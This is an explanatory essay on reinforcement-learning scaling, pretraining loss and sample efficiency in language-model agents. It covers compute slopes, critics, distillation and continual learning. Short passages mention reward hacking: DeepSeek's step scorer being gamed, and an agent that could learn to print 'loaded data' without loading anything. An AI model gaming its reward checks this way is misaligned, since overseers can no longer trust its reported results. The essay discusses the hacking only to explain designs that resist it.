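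Epoch AI also considers the data limited. Ord read the slopes off a few points, on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. He has since found a labeled version that confirms the factor of 100. But the slope can also vary a lot with the training algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI could double its slope, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and scaling RL would improve performance as much as scaling inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL while it was such a small part of the total cost.

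Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year, so a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. The trend may be slower outside benchmarks, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Falling costs help someone waiting to delegate a particular task, but they don't show that RL scales better at the frontier.

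### Do longer rollouts explain the shallow slope?

Ord connects RL's poor scaling to the small amount of information in an RL score, but that alone can't explain the slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every level of performance, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but stay just as steep. The line gets flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. When a reader pointed this out, Ord agreed, and they discussed whether longer rollouts could be the cause.

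During the RL training of DeepSeek's R1, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If rollouts get longer in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute pays for only ten times as many steps. If performance also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is halved:

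gain ∝ log(steps) = log(√compute) = ½ log(compute)

That would explain a factor of two. By Ord's figures, RL needs six tenfold increases in compute where pretraining needs two, which is a factor of three, so a factor of 1.5 remains unexplained. The reader guessed that the true total was between 1.5 and 2. A GPT-sized gain would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than the 1,000,000 times in Ord's estimate.

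The reader argued partly that, while RL was cheap, companies could add compute much faster than good training tasks. A model that trains for too long on the same tasks learns less and less that is useful elsewhere. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks, which should improve the slope.

The calculation is only approximate, because performance may not follow the logarithm of the number of steps. But if it is roughly right, it poses a particular problem for agents, which need to train on longer and longer tasks. Trainers could limit the length of rollouts, but Khatri and colleagues found that this also has a drawback.

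### Controlled experiments

OpenAI's charts don't show what would have happened with a different method. To find out, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing RL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others. They describe each run with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

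R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run would reach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the later results closely matched. This let them examine whether each design choice raised the model's performance ceiling or only helped the model reach it sooner.

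| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Higher ceiling (61% instead of 52%) |
| Newer loss functions instead of DAPO's | Higher ceiling |
| Generating new rollouts while training continues | Faster |
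| Other ways of averaging the loss or scaling the advantages | Slightly faster, if anything |

The division isn't exact. Once the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, undoing any single algorithmic choice mostly slowed training and hardly changed the ceiling. Methods that looked better early on sometimes had lower ceilings, so a short experiment can lead researchers to pick the wrong one.

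These curves look much steeper than OpenAI's. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. At ten times C_mid, the model has 99% of the gain. Ord's figure of 10,000 times would correspond to a B of about 0.3, on a curve that runs from zero to 100%. So with one small model and a fixed set of problems, RL improves performance quickly and then levels off, whereas OpenAI's models kept improving over four tenfold increases in compute. OpenAI may have had many more problems, and more varied ones. In that case, more compute would help little without more tasks to train on.

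It is hard to predict where performance will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this usually happens only late in training, after far more compute than most researchers can afford. Until then, a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a curve with a ceiling both fit the results almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to about twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do. Extrapolations to a million times the compute therefore deserve little trust.

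### Was the fast progress since 2024 a one-time gain?

In early 2026, some forecasters argued that time horizons had grown so fast since 2024 because RL started as a small part of the budget, so companies could increase it tenfold at little cost. Once RL used as much compute as pretraining, it could grow only as fast as the companies' total compute, and the doubling time for horizons would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, and they would stay about ten times longer.

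Skeptics replied that a long trend is always made up of separate advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it. RL may have kept progress going in 2025, and another advance could take its place.

The timing of the acceleration fits the RL explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found that progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which is based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. However, companies began using more RL and more inference compute within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

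The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) describes a METR study of progress inside Anthropic. METR found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already includes most of the RL boom. The results for Anthropic's internal models don't fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed, though one could argue for that from public models alone.

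This is evidence against a general return to the old pace, but RL itself may still have given a one-time gain. METR thinks most of the recent acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. Returns to RL compute may have fallen while other sources of progress, including pretraining, grew.

### Better pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. He uses log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

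*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Yet by Lee's figures, the 50% time horizon rose about 90-fold over the same period, from four minutes to six hours. Most of that improvement must have come after pretraining, from RL, longer reasoning and better scaffolds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a closer comparison. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from RL.

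These comparisons are the best evidence that RL produced enormous gains while it was being scaled up from a small base. But the flat stretch may hide some improvement in pretraining. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could have the same loss.

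The loss began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, excluding an internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

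A better base model makes RL more productive because it succeeds more often before RL begins, so fewer rollouts are wasted, and because its performance can level off at a higher point. When Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a much larger model, that model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Pachocki similarly says that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that RL is one way to bring them out. For example, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which is why OpenAI then trained reasoning models.

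This weakens Ord's conclusion more than any dispute over slopes does. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and worried that companies were losing their ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. If pretraining is improving again, developers don't have to rely on ever larger amounts of RL with the same base model. But OpenAI's record doesn't show how much more RL achieves when loss falls by a given amount. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on RL. Loss therefore can't show directly how dependable an agent will be.

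The faster fall in loss may also be partly a one-time gain. OpenAI attributes the speedup mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute almost at once. GPT-5 did use less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes to a shortage of GPUs and to cheaper ways of improving models. A full-size successor would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months.

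Ord says the bend could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same sample, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but one score isn't enough to confirm a change in speed. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and compute. The fast pace is more likely to last if AI takes over more of the research, and OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

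## Can agents be made to learn more from each attempt?

Developers can try to make agents learn more from each rollout instead of running more rollouts. Several methods do this, but all of them need extra information, such as a check on intermediate steps, an error message, or a model that can already do the task. The largest measured efficiency gains come from having a stronger model grade every token, which doesn't help the developer of the strongest model. Most of the methods have been tried only on short tasks, and some work less well as rollouts get longer.

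### Scoring intermediate steps

If every step had its own score, a failed rollout could still teach the model which steps were sound. DeepSeek tried scoring steps for R1 and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to determine, because models judge steps unreliably and people are too slow. Third, developers have to keep retraining the scorer because of reward hacking.

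The first problem is easier for agents, because each turn (a message or tool call, followed by a result) is a natural step. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a network's estimate of how well the agent would do changed mostly between turns, so they assign credit mainly by turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for each step, and gives the step credit more weight where the model's choice of action was uncertain.

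A program can sometimes solve the second problem. Yang and colleagues, who trained agents to do machine-learning tasks, had a separate language model insert print statements into the agent's code to show how far it ran before failing. A failed program scored −10, plus 0.1 for each of seven checkpoints it passed, such as loading the data. A valid submission received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. They also gave slow actions more weight, to correct the bias toward fast ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, on eight of the tasks, and by an average of 22% across all 12.

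The scoring was designed to resist cheating. The agent did not write the print statements itself, because it could then have learned to print "loaded data" without loading anything. Checkpoints alone could never raise a score above −9.3, so a working program always scored far higher. But the checkpoints depended on knowing the steps in advance. Nearly every machine-learning program loads data and trains a model, while few other projects have such a fixed outline.

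### Estimating progress with a critic

A critic is a second network that estimates, at each point in a rollout, how well it will turn out. If the estimated chance of success falls from 60% to 20% after an edit, the edit gets an advantage of about −0.4, even if the agent later recovers and passes the tests. GRPO would give that edit the same positive advantage as everything else in the successful rollout.

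DeepSeek also avoided critics for R1, because a model that reasons at length often revises what it wrote earlier, which makes the final result hard to predict from a partial answer. Training with a critic was also sensitive to a setting called λ, which controls how far the advantages rely on the critic's estimates instead of the final score. At the common value of 0.95, PPO (the older algorithm, which uses a critic) did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems, but at 1 it nearly caught up. The weight on the final score shrinks by a factor of λ with each token, so at 0.95 a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of its advantage from that score. Newer versions of PPO raise λ for longer rollouts to prevent this.

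Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested a newer version on agents by training a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, with rollouts of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, the critic raised test scores by up to 5.9 points. A run with a critic and 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. Each result comes from a single training run.

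Their explanation uses the angle between an update and the direction that would most improve the expected reward. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. On average, it is roughly:

cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would give. A critic usually lowers ν, but its mistakes also lower c, which extra data cannot correct. Critics therefore help most when rollouts are scarce.

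The updates also got noisier as tasks got longer, though in theory they don't have to. On a simulated running robot, GRPO's ν rose from 144 for episodes of five actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. If c is 1, a batch of 128 rollouts gives a cosine of about 0.69 for the short episodes and 0.18 for the long ones.

This makes critics look promising for long agent tasks, where each rollout takes a lot of compute. But Wei and colleagues gave their critic the hidden tests and target state of each task, and open-ended work may have neither.

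### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Task selection is meant to make each score more informative without changing how attempts are scored. If a task has a pass rate of p, the average squared advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.05 at 5% and about 0.01 at 1%, so a rollout on a task with a 50% pass rate carries about 25 times as much signal as one on a task with a 1% pass rate.

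The benefit may be mostly saved compute rather than a better final model. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, leaving out the prompts that the base model never solved didn't raise GRPO's accuracy, possibly because some of them became solvable during training.

An agent's pass rate averages about 50% on tasks near its 50% time horizon, but a task's length is a poor guide to its individual pass rate. METR ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that they usually either always succeed or always fail at a given task. Trainers therefore have to measure each task's pass rate, and an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The rate also changes as the model learns, so they have to keep measuring it, which takes a lot of time and compute when each rollout lasts hours.

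Selecting tasks by pass rate can also work against dependability. A trainer who keeps tasks with pass rates near 50% will drop those that an agent completes 95% of the time, which may be the ones people most want to delegate.

### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts a task and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, reads the attempt. The advantage of each token is:

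Â = log π_teacher − log π_student

Here π is the probability each model gave the token. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the advantage is −3.9. The teacher only has to read, which is much cheaper than writing. The method needs no verifier, and the student can learn from an unfinished rollout. As in DAgger, the student learns what to do in situations that its own mistakes have led to.

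In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that led to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

The savings can be large. The table gives results that the developers of the Qwen models reported for AIME 2024.

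| Training | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | |
| With RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, researchers trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. They conclude that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on takes little compute once a model has found it. So distillation can spread what RL discovers, as when DeepSeek merged its specialists into one model, but the original search still requires compute.

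DeepSeek reached a similar view after training a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of RL. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's written answers. DeepSeek recommended this second method, called distillation, for small models, but thought that going further might still take stronger base models and more RL.

Training a student model to imitate a higher-scoring teacher can make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through RL and trained it to imitate a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher. The small model fell back to about its level before RL. They argue that the teacher had learned from much the same data as the student's original version, so the student had nothing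 new to learn from it and lost the better behavior it had gained through RL.

The teacher's grades also become less useful as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through long solutions. This raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 after 16,000. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) studied customer-service agents and found that as a response got longer, the teacher increasingly agreed with whatever the student had written, and its scores became worse at separating right from wrong.

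With agents, the teacher may be able to rescue the student and still be bad at scoring its actions. Zhao and Yu (*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, 2026) trained students on household tasks, shopping and science experiments in text-based simulations, with a limit of 15 or 30 turns. One student ran out of turns in a third of the household and science episodes and more than half of the shopping ones. Looking around again is reasonable at any given moment, so the teacher's scores didn't discourage it. RL would have discouraged it, because an unfinished episode earns no reward.

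To fix this, Zhao and Yu let the teacher take over where it disagrees most with the student, and they keep the takeover if it appears to finish the task. They then fine-tune the teacher to grade as if it had seen that ending. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter student and a 9-billion-parameter teacher.

| Environment | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, repaired teacher |
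|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 63.1% | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| Shopping | 33.5% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Science experiments | 32.0% | 34.6% | 47.8% |

The student ended up well ahead of its teacher, so the teacher's success rate doesn't strictly limit the student's. But such gains may not last. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed two students through ordinary distillation. Their success rates on tasks the teacher never solved fell by 27.4 and 22.1 points between their peak and the end of training, while their success rates on tasks the teacher always solved stayed near their peak.

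### Learning from error messages

A developer without a stronger teacher model can give the same model extra information and have it grade its own attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version of this SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. If a program crashes because it divides by zero, the trainer adds the error message to the prompt, and the model recomputes how likely each token of its attempt is. Tokens that become less likely get a negative advantage, and the model learns to make the same judgment without the message. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, the trainer can also add that solution to the prompt.

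SDPO uses the information in error messages, which is lost when a failed attempt only receives a score of zero. On 131 programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many rollouts to match GRPO's final accuracy. It depends on the model's ability to understand the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A later test is much less favorable. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the original experiment trained and evaluated on the same problems, although it held back half of the test cases. They evaluated on separate problems and trained for 200 steps.

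| Model | Change on new problems with SDPO | Change on new problems with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

The model trained with SDPO still did well on the training problems, even with test cases it hadn't seen, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. Adhinarta and colleagues also trained one model separately in each of four sciences and in tool use. After SDPO training in any of the sciences, its average accuracy in the other fields fell by 7 to 17 points. With GRPO, the average changed by about two points at most.

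If the extra information turned the model into an ideal teacher, self-distillation and the policy gradient would provably push the model in the same direction. In measurements on Qwen3 models, self-distillation often pushed the model away from the direction that would have helped it on new problems.

One likely reason is that a model expresses less uncertainty when it has seen the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training a model to express much less uncertainty can substantially harm its reasoning, even if every training example is correct. SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues saw as a gain in efficiency. The shorter answers may also mean that the model had stopped checking its work.

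The extra information may matter less than it appears to. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, studied a related method that shows the self-teacher a worked solution. For one small model, much of the improvement remained when they withheld the solution. The student had mostly learned to make better use of reasoning it could already do.

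Learning one problem very well is useful when only that problem matters. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on individual programming questions so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving a given one within 64 attempts. After each failure, the model updated its weights using the error message and tried again, whereas ordinary RL would have had no successful attempt to learn from. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

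### Rewriting the instructions

Written feedback can also improve an agent without changing its weights. GEPA, a method from 2025, runs an agent on a few tasks and has a language model read the record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the agent's instructions. It keeps several versions that do best on different tasks and combines their lessons. In its developers' tests, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

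Adding a sentence such as "check the date format before you search" to an agent's instructions can teach it something that RL would need many rollouts to teach. The new instructions are also easy to read and undo. But they can only direct abilities the model already has, and they can overfit the training tasks, just as weights can. Rewriting instructions also requires a way to score the results, to check whether each rewrite helped.

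### Learning during use

All of these methods normally run before anyone uses the agent. Patel argued in 2025 that the bigger obstacle is that models don't improve on the job as people do. When Patel wrote an essay with a model and corrected its drafts, the model began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel compared working with such models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better notes for the next.

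Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that much of this is a matter of effort. A user could keep corrected drafts and put them in the prompt each time. Patel also complained that when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarized a long session, it would leave out the reason for a hard-won optimization, so it would then undo the optimization. Zvi suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as a programmer would.

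Within a session, coding agents in 2026 mostly learn from whatever is in the context window. When the window fills up, a summary replaces the history and may leave out details. A lesson usually lasts beyond the session only if someone has written it in a file that the next session reads. Codex and Claude Code, for example, both read a file of standing instructions when they start. This kind of memory can support very long projects. The agents that wrote a C compiler worked over nearly 2,000 sessions and passed information from one to the next through files, mainly the code and the tests. But a file can hold only what someone thought to write down, and it takes up space in the context window each time the agent reads it.

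Updating the weights would avoid both limits, but new training tends to damage old skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, then tested its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Knowledge of the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained only on documents | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
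| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. A model can therefore recover lost skills from an earlier copy of itself, so a developer could alternate between training on new material and restoring lost skills. The experiment went through this cycle only once, so it doesn't show whether the method would still work after a hundred rounds.

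Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi quotes, thinks RL could in principle work much like learning on the job, where a person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. He thinks AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update, but that both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

### What each method needs

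| Method | Needs a verifier? | Needs a stronger teacher? | Longest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | Yes, for the steps too | No | Whole machine-learning programs |
| Critic | Yes | No | 64 turns |
| Task selection | Yes | No | Single answers |
| On-policy distillation | No | Usually | 30 turns |
| Self-distillation | Feedback, or a successful attempt | No | Single programs |
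| Rewriting instructions | Yes | No | Short agent tasks |
| Written memory | No, though tests help | No | A project of nearly 2,000 sessions |
| Weight updates during use | Depends on the method | No | One round of new documents |

Written memory is the only method with a track record on projects that would take a person weeks, and it leaves the model unchanged. Among the training methods, critics have the best evidence on long rollouts, but that evidence comes from a small model taking 64 turns, which is still far from a day's work. On-policy distillation can make a long-task skill easier to copy once some model has it. The strongest models still have to get the skill another way, in practice mostly through better pretraining or more RL on tasks that a program can check.

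## Do people learn from far less data, and does it matter?

A person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while a frontier language model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, and that making models larger can't close the gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts, but most ways of counting still show one. The gap matters little for common work, which developers can train agents to do in advance, and much more for jobs full of unusual situations.

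### What the counts include

Patel assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 210 million words, so Patel's total is about right, though a word is often slightly more than one token. Patel calls the gap between people and models close to a million-fold, which would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio about 165,000.

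The person's count includes only language, while the model's includes code and text in many languages on nearly every subject. The model ends up knowing far more facts than any person. The model's count would be larger if it included RL.

Children also learn by seeing, hearing and touching things. Patel guesses that including the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the data is counted in bits instead, people receive more than language models do. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated, from recordings of guinea-pig cells, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so at that rate one retina would have sent about 2 quadrillion bits.

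| What one counts | Person | DeepSeek-V4 | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, in words or tokens | 200 million | 33 trillion | The model, 165,000 times |
| Language and senses, in tokens (middle of Patel's range) | 100 billion | 33 trillion | The model, 330 times |
| Output of one eye by age 12, against text at Ord's 3 bits per token | 2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹⁴ bits | The person, 20 times |

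Much of what the eye sends is redundant, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, also object that people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. As Byrnes recalls, vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. On those figures, a deafblind person would receive at most about 10¹³ bits, or a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4 got from text.

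The sheer volume of sensory data therefore can't explain why people are capable, which rules out the last row of the table. But the argument from blindness doesn't establish that the first row is the right comparison, because 10¹³ bits is still more than 10,000 times what 200 million words carry at 3 bits each, and it includes touch and the results of the person's own actions.

Patel also says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This seems doubtful for people who grew up among signers, because they see language all day much as hearing children hear it.

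Another common reply is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network, and puts it at 3 gigabytes. It is actually about 750 megabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each), whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning. That could still be a large advantage, because a short program can specify a lot of useful structure.

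### How much data would a larger model save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain may be larger than any current model. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. To test whether size could explain the gap, Patel uses the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

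L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. The data saved by an infinitely large model follows in four steps:

1. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
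2. The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, so together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can grow to fill its place without raising the loss, so the smaller dataset, D′, satisfies B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. The saving is therefore D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

A, B and E have dropped out, so only the two exponents matter. The original exponents (α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849) give a saving of a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), gives 6.2, with exponents of 0.3511 and 0.4587. Patel's factor of about ten is a little high, but close enough for a model trained in the way the calculation assumes.

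Frontier models aren't trained that way, though. Developers use smaller models and far more data than would be best for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run during RL and for users. A later essay on Patel's site, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, says they use up to 100 times as much data relative to model size. If a model has k times the compute-optimal data for its size, its parameter term is larger relative to its data term, and the saving becomes:

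D/D′ = (1 + (β/α) × k^β)^(1/β)

| Data, relative to the compute-optimal amount | Original constants | Besiroglu and colleagues | 2026 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 times | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| 100 times | 144 | 179 | 217 |

In the last row of the table, Patel's factor is more than ten times too low. A model can get much of the benefit without being infinitely large. Using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found, a twentyfold increase in parameters, enough to match Patel's count of synapses, would cut the data needed by a factor of about four at the compute-optimal point and nearly 70 for the most overtrained model. Models therefore use so much data partly because developers choose to save money. Even so, a factor of 179 would reduce a 165,000-fold gap only to about 900-fold, so Patel's conclusion still holds when data is measured in words.

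The formula also applies the scaling law far outside the range in which anyone has fitted it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because the larger model overfitted, learning accidental details of its training text. Kim and colleagues fixed this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more.

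They estimate that with unlimited compute, the stronger penalty would match the standard recipe with 2.29 times less data, and the two changes together with 5.17 times less. These estimates are partly extrapolated, but averaging five models they trained reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold reduction. Its ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

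Repeating the data more often helps too. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new data, after which the gains fall quickly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that the number of useful passes depends on the training setup. With a better batch size, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 20 passes instead of eight.

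Developers have had little reason to work on learning from less data, because new text was easy to get. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows only 3%. But a model trained on only as much text as a person reads still performs poorly. With 200 million training tokens, the loss of their best recipe is estimated to level off at 3.17, compared with about 1.9 if data were unlimited.

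Loss is also an odd measure for comparing models with people, who are worse at predicting the next token than language models were in 2022. The important quantity for an agent is the number of examples it needs to learn the next skill, which is hard to infer directly from loss. OpenAI notes that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

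### What a learner already knows

Millidge attributes people's faster learning of Atari games to the useful skills they start with, which the network lacks. The same explanation applies to other comparisons. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after training on about 18 years of human games and the equivalent of roughly 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in under a year.

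Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people by making it useless in a simple platform game. They turned ladders, spikes and monsters into plain blocks, filled the background with misleading textures, made similar objects look different, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing moves. An RL agent on a smaller version of the game was mostly unaffected, since it had never relied on those cues. It slowed down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

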